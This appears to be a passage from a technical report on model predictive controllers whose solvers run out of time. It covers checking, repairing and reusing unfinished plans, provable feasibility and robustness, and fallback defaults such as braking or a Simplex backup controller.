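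The team tested this approach with RRT*, a path planner that grows a tree of randomly sampled routes and gradually improves the best one. They sent a stop request after 200 milliseconds and varied the size of each piece from 1 to 4,096 iterations. With small pieces, the planner completed fewer iterations because scheduling took up time. Large pieces were more efficient but delayed the response on a single thread. A second thread kept the delay low for every size because it could handle the request while the planner was still working.

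A planner that responded quickly to a stop request did not always return a plan. One design prepared a result only after each complete block of iterations. The first block of 4,096 iterations sometimes took more than 200 milliseconds, and if the planner was cancelled before the block finished, it returned no path. Preparing the result after the stop request uses the work from an unfinished block, but it adds to the delay when a quick response matters most.

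Large pieces also disrupted other tasks. The team added a 10-millisecond task that was supposed to run every 100 milliseconds on the planner's thread. With pieces of 4,096 iterations, the scheduler skipped about 25% of the task's runs and never made them up. At 1,024 iterations it skipped about 4%, and at 256 or fewer it skipped none. On a real robot, the skipped task might read a distance sensor.

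### What the solver can leave behind

When the solver stops, the program may have any of four kinds of unfinished output:

| Output | Example | What the program needs to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A feasible plan with no proof that it is optimal | The incumbent from branch and bound | The plan still satisfies every constraint, given the latest measurements |
| A point that breaks constraints | A half-finished path from an interior-point method | Which constraints it breaks, by how much, and whether a repair works |
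| A plan for only the first steps | A route as far as the next junction | The steps are feasible, and a safe continuation exists after the last one |
| A bound with no plan | Proof that no plan can cost less than 100 | Whether a stored plan is available, since there is nothing new to carry out |

A feasible plan with a large optimality gap can be safe, because the gap concerns only the objective. A program that rejects such a plan because of its gap may replace it with a fallback that is worse in every respect. The gap matters more when a poor plan is costly in itself, as in scheduling power stations.

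A plan for the first few steps can satisfy every constraint and still end in a state where a later violation is unavoidable. Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. Its plan covers the next second and ends at the same speed with 6 metres of clear road ahead. Every planned step is feasible, but by the end the vehicle can no longer stop in time. Lee points out that even a fully optimised MPC plan can have this flaw, because it also ends at a fixed horizon. The next section covers controllers that are proven to avoid it.

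If the solver stops with a lower bound on cost but no plan, the system has nothing new to carry out, but the bound can still help to judge a stored plan. If the bound is 100 and yesterday's plan is still feasible at a cost of 110, a better plan could save at most 10, or 9.1% of yesterday's cost. The bound may also show that more computing is pointless, for example if it exceeds the highest cost the system allows.

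### Testing the result

Lee recommends checking every solution for constraint violations, actuator limits, agreement with the dynamics and timeliness before a controller uses it, even when the solver reports success. Dao and colleagues rechecked 152,116 solutions that their solver had reported as solved, some of them with reduced accuracy, and 301 failed. That is about one in 500, or one every ten seconds on average for a controller that sends 50 commands a second. A reported failure can also be misleading, since some of the cut-off Torc plans already matched the motion model.

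The program checks each constraint by calculating its residual, the amount by which the solution violates it. Solvers always permit small violations, so designers have to choose a tolerance for each constraint in physical units. Dao and colleagues allowed rotor thrust to exceed its limit by up to 0.001 newtons and tilt by up to 0.0001 radians. They also rejected any solution that contained an infinite or undefined number.

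The physical size of a solver's default tolerance depends on the units of the constraint. IPOPT normally allows a violation of 0.0001, but it may also stop after 15 "acceptable" iterations in a row, with violations of up to 0.01. That is a centimetre if the constraint is in metres, but 10 metres if it is in kilometres. IPOPT also relaxes limits on individual variables very slightly before it starts, and COIN-OR notes that the final report of violations leaves this out. Calculating the residuals from the original constraints is therefore safer than reading them from the solver's report.

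Actuator limits need a separate check because they determine whether the machine can carry out the command. The program compares each command with the available torque, thrust, steering angle or braking force, and with how quickly each can change.

To check the dynamics, the program starts from the current state, applies the planned commands to the motion model and compares the resulting positions with those in the plan. In the Torc calculations that were cut off, the error after one step exceeded 20 centimetres in one case in 20 and 74 centimetres in one in 100. The program also has to check what happens between the planned points. At 50 km/h, points 0.1 seconds apart are 1.4 metres apart, so both could be clear of a narrow post between them.

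The program checks that the command can still reach the actuators before the deadline. It has to do this last because the other checks take time.

Strict checks can reject plans that would have worked. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes a robot controller that performs one solver iteration per control step, then checks the limits on the robot's state and the distance to obstacles. If either check fails, it reuses the previous solution. It does not check a further safety constraint, calculated by a neural network, because requiring exact satisfaction had caused many unnecessary emergency stops. Skipping this check may be reasonable for a constraint that is itself an approximation, but the evidence that small violations are safe to ignore then comes from tests rather than from a check at each step.

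### Repairing a rejected result

The simplest repair is to clip a command to its limit. This makes the command possible but changes the motion that follows. Suppose a cart moving at 1 metre per second has 0.2 metres left in which to stop, and the unfinished plan brakes at 3 metres per second squared. That would stop the cart in 0.17 metres. If the brakes can only manage 2 metres per second squared, the clipped command stops it in 0.25 metres, which is too far. Lee therefore warns that clipping does not always restore feasibility.

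After clipping, the program has to recalculate the motion. When a joint torque exceeds its limit, the controller in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* caps the torque, calculates the resulting acceleration and updates the robot's predicted state. The repaired plan is effectively a new plan, so it needs the same checks for obstacles and other constraints as the original.

The Torc planner's repair, described earlier, also recalculates the motion, and it changes nothing when the solver has finished normally. Across the 150 simulated scenes, the planner with this repair averaged 0.4 percentage points higher than the recorded human drivers on compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules. But an average can hide individual failures: in the team's main comparison, which had no time limit, the overall difference was close to zero, yet compliance with the rule against crossing the road edge was 2.9 points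 lower than for the human drivers.

Another option is to solve an easier problem. *Efficient Hybrid Hard–Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) describes a driving planner that tests each solution against its hard constraints. If the solution fails, the planner solves the problem once more without the soft preferences, but with the same limits on distance, speed and control. If that fails too, it uses an emergency command from a prepared set. The planner therefore gives up comfort before safety. The budget above leaves no time for a second calculation, so a designer who wanted to use this method would have to stop the first one much earlier.

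When no repair works, the program discards the result. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) suggests continuing with the previous plan or stopping within the permitted driving area, among other options. A later section of this report compares such defaults.

### Answers that arrive late

Even a perfect plan can be useless if it starts from the wrong place. If a planner takes 100 milliseconds and starts from the position measured at the beginning of the cycle, a car travelling at 50 km/h will be 1.4 metres past that position when the plan takes effect.

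The usual remedy is to predict where the machine will be when the plan begins. As Lee describes it, the program takes the latest measurement and applies the motion model up to the expected starting time, including any commands that will remain active while the solver runs. It shifts the forecasts for other vehicles and obstacles to the same time. Each plan also carries a timestamp and a record of the measurements behind it, so the program can detect a plan that arrives too late and update or discard it.

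Choosing a planning interval is harder when solving times vary widely. In *ASAP-MPC*, Dirckx, Bos and colleagues (2024) flew a simulated drone whose planning software ran on a small onboard computer. The median calculation took 45 milliseconds and the longest took 542, but the drone needed a new command every 20 milliseconds. Planning at a fixed interval of 542 milliseconds would have given every calculation enough time, but the drone would have reacted slowly to moving obstacles.

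The method always plans from a point further along the current path. If the program looks 600 milliseconds ahead, then at time 0 it starts planning from where the drone should be at 600 milliseconds. If the solver finishes at 45 milliseconds, the program attaches the new path at the 600-millisecond point and immediately starts another calculation from the position expected at 645 milliseconds. A calculation can take up to 600 milliseconds, after which the program triggers an emergency reaction. While the solver runs, a simpler and faster controller keeps the drone on the existing path.

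Starting each new path from the drone's measured position could make the drone zigzag. While the solver computes the new path, the fast controller pushes the drone back towards the old one. The new path then starts away from the drone, and the controller suddenly has to steer towards it, so the next measurement is off the path again. Dirckx and colleagues avoid this by starting each path from a point on the previous one.

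The method assumes that the drone will be near that point. In the simulated flights, the error along one axis was at most 14 centimetres in 99% of measurements, for a drone with a radius of 30 centimetres. The researchers suggest adding a margin for such errors to the required distance from obstacles. Planning from further ahead also fixes more of the path in advance. If a drone flying at 5 metres per second plans from 600 milliseconds ahead, the next 3 metres of its path are already fixed, and only the emergency reaction can help if an obstacle appears there.

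Answers can still arrive late when the solver is stopped sooner. On a simplified truck-driving task, Dirckx and colleagues compared their method with one that performs a single solver iteration per update. That iteration took 18 milliseconds on average, while a different solver completed the whole optimisation in 8 milliseconds. The truck moved further between the slow updates, so each previous solution was a worse starting point for the next. The single-iteration paths could also break the constraints.

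### Acting before the plan is complete

A machine can also gain time by starting to act before it finishes planning. *Metareasoning for Interleaved Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Shperberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who has to reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes.

The traveller can take a lift (2 minutes) and then a train, which leaves in 6 minutes and takes 22. The train has an 80% chance of stopping at the right terminal. If it doesn't, the traveller will be late. Finding out where it stops takes 7 minutes of planning, and the train will have left by then.

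The other option is to phone for a taxi (2 minutes), take the lift (2 minutes) and ride for 20 minutes. Paying at the end takes either 1 minute or 10, with equal probability. Completing the taxi plan takes either 1 minute or 8, also with equal probability. The phone does not work in the lift, so taking the lift first rules out the taxi.

If the traveller waits for a complete plan before doing anything, only the taxi can succeed, and only if both the planning and the payment are quick. The probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The best strategy is to spend one minute on the taxi plan. If this produces a plan with a quick payment, the traveller calls the taxi. Otherwise, the traveller takes the lift and boards the train, and finishes planning on the way. The probability of success is

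0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 85%.

Elboher and colleagues also simulated the choice between unfinished plans, using data from sliding-tile puzzles with tight deadlines. With 50 candidate plans, one method found a solution in time in 18% of cases when it had to finish planning before acting, while a version that could act during the search succeeded in 78%. That version first chose which plan to work on, then started the plan's next action only if waiting would make the plan too late.

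Elboher and colleagues proved that if a program has the latest start time for each plan's remaining steps, some optimal strategy delays every action as long as possible without making the plan late. Acting earlier may rule out other plans, and it gains nothing because planning can continue during the action anyway. The proof assumes that actions always have their expected effect and that the world does not otherwise change. On a real road, waiting until the last moment would leave no margin for a slow brake or a late sensor reading.

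The model also maximises the chance of success and treats all failures as equal. A 15% chance of missing a flight may be acceptable, but the same chance of getting stuck halfway through overtaking would not be. So before a vehicle acts on an incomplete plan, its program needs to check that the vehicle could still reach a safe state after the action, even if the planner never finds the remaining steps.

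## Controllers that stay safe when optimisation is cut short

Designers can build this check into model predictive control by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the machine can stay safe indefinitely. If the solver runs out of time at the next step, the machine can follow the rest of the old plan, which still leads to a safe state. Under the right conditions, this keeps the machine within its limits and brings it to its target even if the solver finishes no calculation after the first.

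### Why the plan does not have to be optimal

Early proofs that MPC works assumed that the solver finds the best plan at every step. For nonlinear systems this is often unrealistic even without a deadline, because the solver may settle on a plan that is better only than similar ones. In 1999 Pierre Scokaert, David Mayne and James Rawlings proved that MPC works without the best plan if every plan is feasible and each new plan has a lower cost than the previous one, by at least the cost of the step just taken.

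A small example shows why this is easy to achieve. A point sits at position x on a line and should move to 0. At each step the controller adds a command u between −1 and 1:

x(next) = x + u.

A plan has three commands and must end exactly at 0. Its cost is the sum of the squared positions before each command. Starting from 2.5, the plan −1, −1, −0.5 passes through 1.5 and 0.5, so its cost is 6.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 8.75.

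The controller carries out the first command and the point moves to 1.5. If the solver now returns nothing, the program can drop the used command from its plan and add a 0 at the end, which holds the point at the target. The shifted plan −1, −0.5, 0 is feasible and has a cost of 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.50. Without any optimisation, the cost has fallen by 6.25, which is the cost of the step just taken.

The plan that cost 8.75 happens to be optimal, but the argument works just as well for a poor one. Here the first plan starts too slowly, and the solver never produces another:

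| Step | Position | Plan | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | −0.5, −1, −1 | 11.25 |
| 1 | 2 | −1, −1, 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The point still reaches the target. The whole journey costs 11.25, which is 29% more than the optimum.

The general proof follows the same steps. The designer chooses a terminal set, in which every plan must end, and a terminal control law, a simple formula that keeps the machine inside that set. The cost of a plan includes a terminal cost, which depends on where the plan ends. Under the terminal control law, the terminal cost has to fall at each step by at least the cost of that step. The program shifts the old plan and appends one command from the terminal control law. The shifted plan no longer includes the step just taken, and the new final step adds no more than the terminal cost loses. Therefore

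cost of shifted plan ≤ cost of old plan − cost of the step just taken.

The program accepts a new plan from the solver only if it is feasible and its cost is no higher than that of the shifted plan, so the inequality holds for whichever plan the program uses. Costs cannot be negative, so the total cost of all future steps cannot exceed the cost of the first plan. The cost per step must therefore shrink towards zero. If only the target has zero cost, the machine must approach the target.

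Feasibility alone does not guarantee that the controller reaches the target. At position 2, the plan 0, −1, −1 is feasible and ends at the target, but a controller that adopted it again at every step would apply the 0 each time and never move. The cost rule prevents this because the plan costs 9 and its shifted version costs only 5.

Another difficulty arises close to the target. Suppose the point starts at 1 with the plan −1, 1, −1, which reaches 0, leaves and comes back. Shifting this plan satisfies the cost rule but moves the point away from the target after it has arrived. *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust* (Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, 2011) excludes such plans by also requiring that, near the target, a plan's cost not exceed the terminal cost at the current position. At 0 the terminal cost is 0, so the only acceptable plan is to stay there. With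 this condition, a machine that starts near its target stays near it, which is part of what control engineers mean by stability.

In practice, the solver starts from the shifted plan and tries to improve it. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) sets out an algorithm in which the controller uses the shifted plan unchanged if the solver fails. This makes the controller an anytime algorithm that has an answer before it starts. But the answer improves during a calculation only if the solver's unfinished plans are feasible. If they break constraints, as the Torc planner's did, the controller has to use the shifted plan every time the solver misses a deadline. In the example above, after three misses in a row the plan contains only zeros from the terminal control law.

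### Ending every plan somewhere safe

The shifted plan also establishes recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a feasible solution now, it will have one at the next step. This depends on the terminal set being control invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some permitted command keeps the system in the set. The target in the example meets this condition because a command of 0 keeps the point there. For a car, the set might contain the states in which it has stopped in a permitted place. Requiring plans to end in this set would rule out the plan in the previous section that left the vehicle too little road to stop.

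*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) recommends a large terminal set, because a small one leaves fewer states from which a feasible plan exists. With three commands and a terminal set containing only 0, the point can start anywhere from −3 to 3. If plans may end anywhere from −1 to 1, it can start anywhere from −4 to 4. A longer horizon also widens the range of feasible starting states, but it gives the solver a larger problem, which makes missed deadlines more likely.

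The guarantee holds only once the program has found a first feasible plan. If the point starts at 3.5, three commands cannot bring it to 0, and there is no old plan to shift. A designer might therefore keep the machine stationary until the program finds a plan, but this isn't possible when the controller restarts while the machine is moving.

### One solver step per sample

Some controllers are designed to act on unfinished calculations. The real-time iteration scheme performs one iteration of a numerical solver in each control period and immediately uses the result. The next calculation starts from that result, so the solver converges gradually over many periods while the machine is moving. Dirckx and colleagues explain that the program does most of the computation before the next measurement arrives and makes only a small correction afterwards, which keeps the delay between measurement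 and command short.

A simplified model shows when this works. Suppose the solver runs one iteration per period, each iteration removes 80% of the distance between the current plan and the best one, and the best plan moves by 1 unit every period. The error settles at 0.25, because 0.2 × (0.25 + 1) = 0.25. Sampling twice as often halves both the movement per period and the error. But if the best plan jumps by a further 10 units, the error after the next iteration is 0.2 × 11.25 = 2.25, and it takes about three more periods to return close to 0.25. During those periods the machine follows plans that may violate constraints. In a real nonlinear problem, a large jump can also leave the solver so far from the solution that it no longer progresses this steadily.

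According to Dirckx and colleagues, the proof requires the scheme to start at the global optimum and sample fast enough, with no jumps in the machine's state or its reference, the path it should follow. A technical condition must also hold for the optimisation problem at every feasible starting state, and the optimum must change continuously with the state and the reference. An abrupt change of target, as in the drone tests by Dao and colleagues, violates the condition against jumps. A pillar directly ahead can violate the continuity condition, because a shift of a centimetre may change the best route from the left side to the right. This helps to explain why the single-iteration paths in the truck comparison described earlier could violate the constraints.

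A related method, advanced-step MPC, lets the solver finish. It predicts where the machine will be several control periods ahead and computes a full solution from there. Meanwhile, it adjusts an existing solution to fit each new measurement. Dirckx and colleagues report that this adjustment is about 100 times faster than computing a full solution.

In *Suboptimal and Reduced-Order MPC via Timescale Separation*, Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026) prove a more general result about unfinished optimisation. Their controller runs a limited number of iterations between samples. It can use many optimisation algorithms and a simplified model that leaves out fast parts of the machine. They treat the solver, the machine and the omitted parts as one system whose components move at different speeds. If the controller samples fast enough, the planning problem stays feasible and the machine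 approaches its target exponentially, meaning that an upper bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor each step.

They tested the method in a physics simulator on a two-link robotic arm with a motor at only one joint. The controller's model left out the build-up of current in the motor, which is much faster than the movement of the arm. The theorem assumes that sampling is "fast enough", but a slow processor may be unable to meet this condition in practice because every sample has to leave time for at least one iteration.

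### Separating progress from performance

Bemporad, Bernardini and Patrinos (2015), in *A Convex Feasibility Approach to Anytime Model Predictive Control*, prove convergence without relying on the cost function. Their controller has to steer the machine into a target set, and it measures how far each predicted state lies outside that set. It adds up these distances for the last plan and uses the total as a limit. In any new plan, the distances for the current and predicted states must together stay within that limit. The total for the predicted states alone then becomes the next limit, so the limit falls whenever the machine is outside the target set.

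Suppose the target set in the earlier example runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and the controller starts from 2.5 with the slow plan −0.5, −1, −1. The predicted positions are 2, 1 and 0. Their distances from the set are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to a budget of 2. When the point reaches 2, that position uses 1.5 of the budget and leaves 0.5 for the new plan's predicted states. Reaching 1 uses the remaining 0.5, so the next position has to be inside the target set.

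The sum has to include the current state. Bemporad and colleagues print a constraint whose sum starts with the next state, and their convergence proof does not hold for that version. For example, a point at 1.5 could adopt the plan 0, 0, −1 at every step, with a total of 2 each time, and never move. Including the current state repairs the proof, and the shifted plan still satisfies the constraint.

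Convergence does not depend on the cost, so designers can choose the cost freely. For example, it could follow an electricity price that changes every hour. In ordinary suboptimal MPC, such a change could give the shifted plan a higher cost than the old one and break the proof. However, a poor plan may still take the machine to the target by a slow or wasteful route.

The solver first looks for any feasible plan by minimising the sum of the squared constraint violations, then improves it by repeatedly halving a range of possible costs. Suppose it has a plan that costs 164 and a proof that no plan can cost less than 100. It looks for a feasible plan costing at most 132. If one exists, it replaces the current plan; otherwise, 132 becomes the new lower bound. Six such tests reduce the gap from 64 to 1. The program can stop between any two tests with a feasible plan and a known optimality gap.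 If it has no processor time, it follows the shifted plan.

The convergence theorem applies to nonlinear machines too, but the solver requires a linear model and convex constraints. Constraints are convex if the straight line between any two permitted states contains only permitted states. Limits on speed and acceleration are usually convex, but obstacle avoidance usually isn't, because a straight line from one side of the obstacle to the other passes through it.

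### Solvers whose every step is feasible

Mehdi Hosseinzadeh and colleagues introduced robust-to-early-termination model predictive control (REAP) in 2023. Its solver can stop after any iteration because every intermediate plan is feasible. *Practical Considerations for Implementing Robust-to-Early Termination Model Predictive Control* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) adapts the original continuous-time method to the discrete steps of a real computer. *REAP-T* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) is a toolbox that applies the method to machines with linear models and constraints.

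The method uses a barrier function, which adds a growing penalty as a plan approaches a limit. The solver moves the plan in small steps that reduce the objective and the penalties together, while adjusting the weights on the constraints. A separate rule controls the size of each step so that the plan never crosses a limit. With unlimited time, the plan converges to the optimum.

This protection has drawbacks. The method tightens the constraints slightly, so the machine's final operating point has to lie strictly inside its limits. Pannocchia and colleagues note that industrial plants often run with an input exactly at its limit because that is the most economical setting, and REAP would rule this out. The toolbox also needs a feasible plan before the controller starts, and computes one with separate software during the design phase. If none exists for the starting state, the toolbox displays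 an error message and stops.

The controller also applies each command one sampling period after measuring the machine's state, which gives the solver the whole period to compute. But a disturbance that arrives just after a measurement has no effect on the commands for nearly two periods.

The choice of terminal set affects how many iterations the solver can complete in the available time. The toolbox can check that the terminal control law would respect every limit for a certain number of future steps. For a machine with four state variables and two inputs, checking the present and the next 20 steps takes 252 linear constraints. The alternative, a smaller terminal set, takes 12 quadratic constraints. It allows more iterations but often requires a longer horizon to reach.

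Schildbach, Zeilinger and colleagues propose a way to use almost any fast controller, even one that would be unstable by itself, in *A Method for Input-to-state Stabilization of Low-Complexity Model Predictive Controllers*. Their program takes a weighted average of that controller's plan and the shifted previous plan. For a linear system with convex constraints, an average of two feasible plans is also feasible, so the program can give more weight to the old plan when the new one is poor.

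### Proving that the solver will finish

Designers can avoid early termination if they can prove that the solver always finishes in time. *Safe-by-Design* (Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis, 2025) points out that nobody can guarantee this for the nonconvex problems that nonlinear MPC usually produces. For convex problems, theory can provide an upper limit on the number of iterations. If a solver needs at most 40 iterations and each takes at most 0.2 milliseconds, the calculation takes at most 8 milliseconds of processor time. The operating system can still interrupt the calculation, as probably happened in the drone tests.

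A proven limit can also be far above the usual running time, and Bemporad and colleagues note that tight estimates are hard to obtain for several popular solvers. Accelerated dual gradient methods do have good limits, but they work on a transformed version of the problem, so the result may violate constraints if they are interrupted.

*Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013) tightens the constraints in advance to allow for the solver's violations. Suppose a vehicle may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and the solver guarantees that its answer violates any limit by at most 0.1. If the designer gives the solver a limit of 1.9, the actual acceleration never exceeds 2. The paper also derives how many iterations the solver needs for a chosen accuracy. A designer can therefore give up some performance to shorten the running time, because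 tighter constraints allow a less accurate solver, which needs fewer iterations.

Another approach moves the hard calculation to the design stage. Explicit MPC computes a table of the best command for every state in advance, so the controller only has to look it up. Olucak and colleagues object that the work needed to prepare this table grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Their method instead computes in advance one function that describes a set of safe states and another that estimates the future cost from each state. The controller then solves a small convex problem that covers only the next instant. It picks the command with the best combination of present cost and change in future cost, while keeping the machine inside the safe set.

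In simulations, this controller turned a spacecraft through large angles about all three axes without pointing its telescope in forbidden directions. It needed much less computing time than established methods and performed about as well. However, the designer first has to find the two functions, which is itself a difficult nonconvex problem.

Kamaldar (2026), in *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control*, replaces a nonlinear problem with a series of convex ones. Take a machine that follows

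x(next) = x + 0.1x² + u.

The right-hand side equals (1 + 0.1x) × x + u. If x was 2 at some point on the last predicted trajectory, the program sets the bracket to 1.2 there, which makes the model linear. It solves the resulting convex problem and gets a new trajectory, perhaps with x = 1.5 at that point. It then changes the bracket to 1.15 and solves again.

Kamaldar proved that near the target these repetitions converge to a single plan, and calculated how many are enough for a given accuracy. Ten repetitions reduce the remaining change by a factor of about 1,000 if each one halves it, and three are enough if each one reduces it to a tenth. Convergence speeds up as the machine approaches its target, so the limit on repetitions is most useful where the problem is easiest. The controller also keeps its feasibility and stability guarantees when the solver stops early, because it starts each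 calculation from the shifted plan.

The simulated tests included a drone with limited thrust and a simplified model of a vehicle that cannot move sideways. Kamaldar's method could bring the vehicle to its target, but a simpler method that uses one linear model for the whole horizon could not. Like the arm and spacecraft tests, these were simulations, so they do not show how the controllers cope with sensor faults or a busy onboard computer.

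### When the model is wrong

The proof for suboptimal MPC assumes that the machine ends up exactly where its model predicted. Suppose the point at 2.5 carries out the command −1, but a gust pushes it to 1.7 instead of 1.5. The shifted plan −1, −0.5, 0 now ends at 0.2. This plan is infeasible if every plan has to end exactly at 0, but still feasible if plans may end anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, which is a good reason to choose a terminal set larger than a single point.

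A gust of 0.6 would be too large even for the larger set. A new feasible plan would still exist, since the point would be at 2.1 and could reach the set in two steps, but the solver would have to find it before the deadline. The guarantee therefore fails if a large disturbance coincides with a late calculation, and an abrupt disturbance can make a late calculation more likely.

Pannocchia and colleagues proved that suboptimal MPC has the same inherent robustness to small disturbances as optimal MPC. If the machine's state is constrained, their proof also requires that a small change in the state needs only a small change in the plan. A car that plans to pass a barrier just before it closes would not meet this condition, because arriving slightly late would require a completely different plan. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because earlier researchers had found nonlinear systems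 in which arbitrarily small disturbances destroy the stability of optimal MPC.

Allan and colleagues removed the need for this assumption but treated limits on the machine's state as soft constraints. They argue that no controller can guarantee hard limits against every disturbance, so a controller must be able to respond when a violation is unavoidable. Their theorem shows that the machine returns to the neighbourhood of its target after small disturbances, but not that it avoids hitting anything on the way. The theorem also proves only that some safe size of disturbance exists, so an engineer has to find out separately whether a particular gust is small enough.

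Robust MPC starts from a known limit on the disturbance and leaves enough room for the worst case. Leister and Koeln (2024), in *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems*, plan a path together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations from it:

command = planned command + gain × (actual state − planned state).

Suppose disturbances can move the point by up to 0.2 per step, and the feedback halves any existing error at each step. The worst possible error is 0.2 after one step, 0.3 after two and 0.35 after three, and it never exceeds 0.4. If the point must stay below 3, the planned path has to stay below 2.8, 2.7 and 2.65 at those steps. Without feedback, the error could reach 0.6 by the third step. The corrections use some of the available command, so the planner has to reserve room for them too. For a nonlinear machine, Leister and Koeln add a margin for the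 error in approximating it with a linear model.

This also provides a better fallback than replaying old commands. If the solver finds no adequate plan, the controller continues along the last valid path and applies the feedback rule, which takes almost no computing time. All constraints still hold as long as the disturbances stay within the assumed limit and the machine's current state is known. In simulations with three different solvers, the method was faster than an existing robust controller and generally needed smaller margins. It applies to tasks of fixed length, such as an aircraft mission, so the designer has to plan separately for what happens afterwards.

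The limit is difficult to choose because a high one produces large margins and may leave no feasible plan, while a low one makes the guarantee fail more often. Pannocchia and colleagues point out that real disturbances can always exceed the limit, so even a robust controller needs a procedure for when no feasible plan remains.

### When a new obstacle appears

A shifted plan satisfies the constraints that applied when the program first checked it. If those constraints change, recursive feasibility is no longer guaranteed. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop. Its plan is to drive on for one second and then brake. Half a second later, with 15 metres of that plan remaining, a pedestrian steps into the road.

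| Distance to the pedestrian (metres) | Remaining plan (15 metres to stop) | Braking at once (10 metres to stop) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 12 | Hits the pedestrian | Stops in time |
| 8 | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the pedestrian |

At 12 metres, a controller that reused its stored plan after a missed deadline would cause a collision that immediate braking would have prevented. The program therefore has to check the stored plan against the latest measurements and have another action ready in case the plan fails, such as a fail-safe trajectory, which the next section covers. At 8 metres, neither the stored plan nor immediate braking would prevent a collision, and the error lies in the earlier decision to drive at that speed.

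Robust planners can apply the same reasoning to obstacles as to gusts, by planning for every position an obstacle could reach. Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 metres from the car's lane and the designer assumes a top speed of 2 metres per second. The pedestrian could enter the lane in 1.5 seconds, so the planner treats that part of the lane as blocked from then on. If the pedestrian is still standing there half a second later, the new forecast blocks the lane only from 2 seconds after the original calculation. The new forecast adds no restrictions to the old one, so the shifted plan remains feasible. If the pedestrian instead runs at 4 metres per second, the forecast was wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

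The forecast also has to cover people the sensors cannot see, such as a child behind a parked van. If the planner allows for a child stepping out at any moment, the car will have to slow almost to a stop beside every parked van. Designers therefore have to choose which movements the guarantee covers, and someone may still move in a way they left out.

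## Choosing a default before it is needed

A default fallback is an action chosen in advance that takes effect when no acceptable new plan is ready at the deadline. One possible default is to continue the previous plan, but this can become dangerous if a pedestrian steps into the planned path. Simpler defaults include repeating the last command, sending a zero command, and braking to a stop.

### What a default has to do

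A default has to be ready before the deadline. If a program starts looking for an emergency manoeuvre only after its planner has timed out, that search also has a deadline, and less time is left to meet it.

The machine must also be able to carry out the default from its present state. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 22.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it cannot rely on stopping as its default when only 20 metres of road are clear.

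The check on the default should be independent of the solver that failed. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes a decision-making framework for robots in which separate programs, called verifiers, test each command regardless of which component produced it. If a command fails, the framework tries another component. A second copy of the same component helps only if its results vary from run to run. Otherwise it will fail in the same way, so the framework also allows backups that use a different method.

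The default has to end somewhere the system can remain. A car might stop in a permitted place. A drone can hover, but only until its battery runs low, so its default also needs a way to land.

A system can have several defaults and try them in order. The driving system that Spieker and colleagues describe first tries to continue its last planned manoeuvre. If that is no longer safe, it follows a fail-safe trajectory, a checked path to a safe state. Its last resort is an emergency stop, which skips verification because the system has nothing else to switch to. The emergency stop therefore has to be simple and predictable, and work without any information about the surroundings.

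The main candidates compare as follows:

| Default | When it works | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | The next correct command would have been similar | Nowhere in particular |
| Send zero | The machine is safe without active control for a while | Depends on the machine |
| Follow the rest of the last plan | The surroundings still match the plan's forecasts | At the end of the plan |
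| Hand over to a backup controller | The machine is still in a state the backup can handle | In the backup's target state |
| Stop | Enough clear space remains | At a standstill, which may or may not be safe |

### Holding the last command or sending zero

Holding the last command and sending zero are the defaults that need the least computation, because neither requires a plan. Which is better depends on what the machine is doing. Suppose the point from the earlier examples, which should reach 0, has just moved from 1.5 to 0.5 with a command of −1, and the next three commands are late. Holding the last command would make the point overshoot the target, while sending zero would leave it at 0.5.

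Suppose a steady wind pushes the point by +1 at every step, and the controller keeps it at 0 with a constant command of −1. Holding the last command keeps the point in place, while a zero command lets it drift away.

| Late commands in a row | No wind, hold | No wind, zero | Wind, hold | Wind, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
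| 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

Luca Schenato reached the same conclusion in 2009 for control commands lost on a network. Each rule outperformed the other in some cases, even for systems with a single state variable.

The best default for steering also depends on what the car is doing. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car that straightens its wheels at 14 metres per second will be about a metre off its path after one second, so holding the steering angle is better. At the start of a lane change, holding the angle is worse, because the car would keep turning and cross the next lane too.

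The effect of a zero command also depends on what it controls. Zero acceleration leaves a car moving at constant speed, while zero thrust makes a drone fall about 1.2 metres in the first half-second.

Holding a command is safest for short interruptions. It was enough for the drifting car described earlier, but not for the drone whose late commands bunched together. A designer could let the system hold a command for one or two control periods and then require it to switch to a default that ends in a safe state.

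### A simpler controller in reserve

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for systems whose main controller is too complicated to verify fully. It adds a simple controller that engineers can prove safe, and a switch between the two. The switch lets the main controller act only if the simple one could still take over safely afterwards.

Suppose the simple controller brakes the cart from the earlier examples, which moves at 1 metre per second and needs 0.25 metres to stop. If the switch decides every 0.1 seconds, the cart travels 0.1 metres between decisions. The switch therefore has to hand over control while at least 0.35 metres remain. If it lets the main controller continue at 0.3 metres, only 0.2 metres will remain at the next decision, which is too late.

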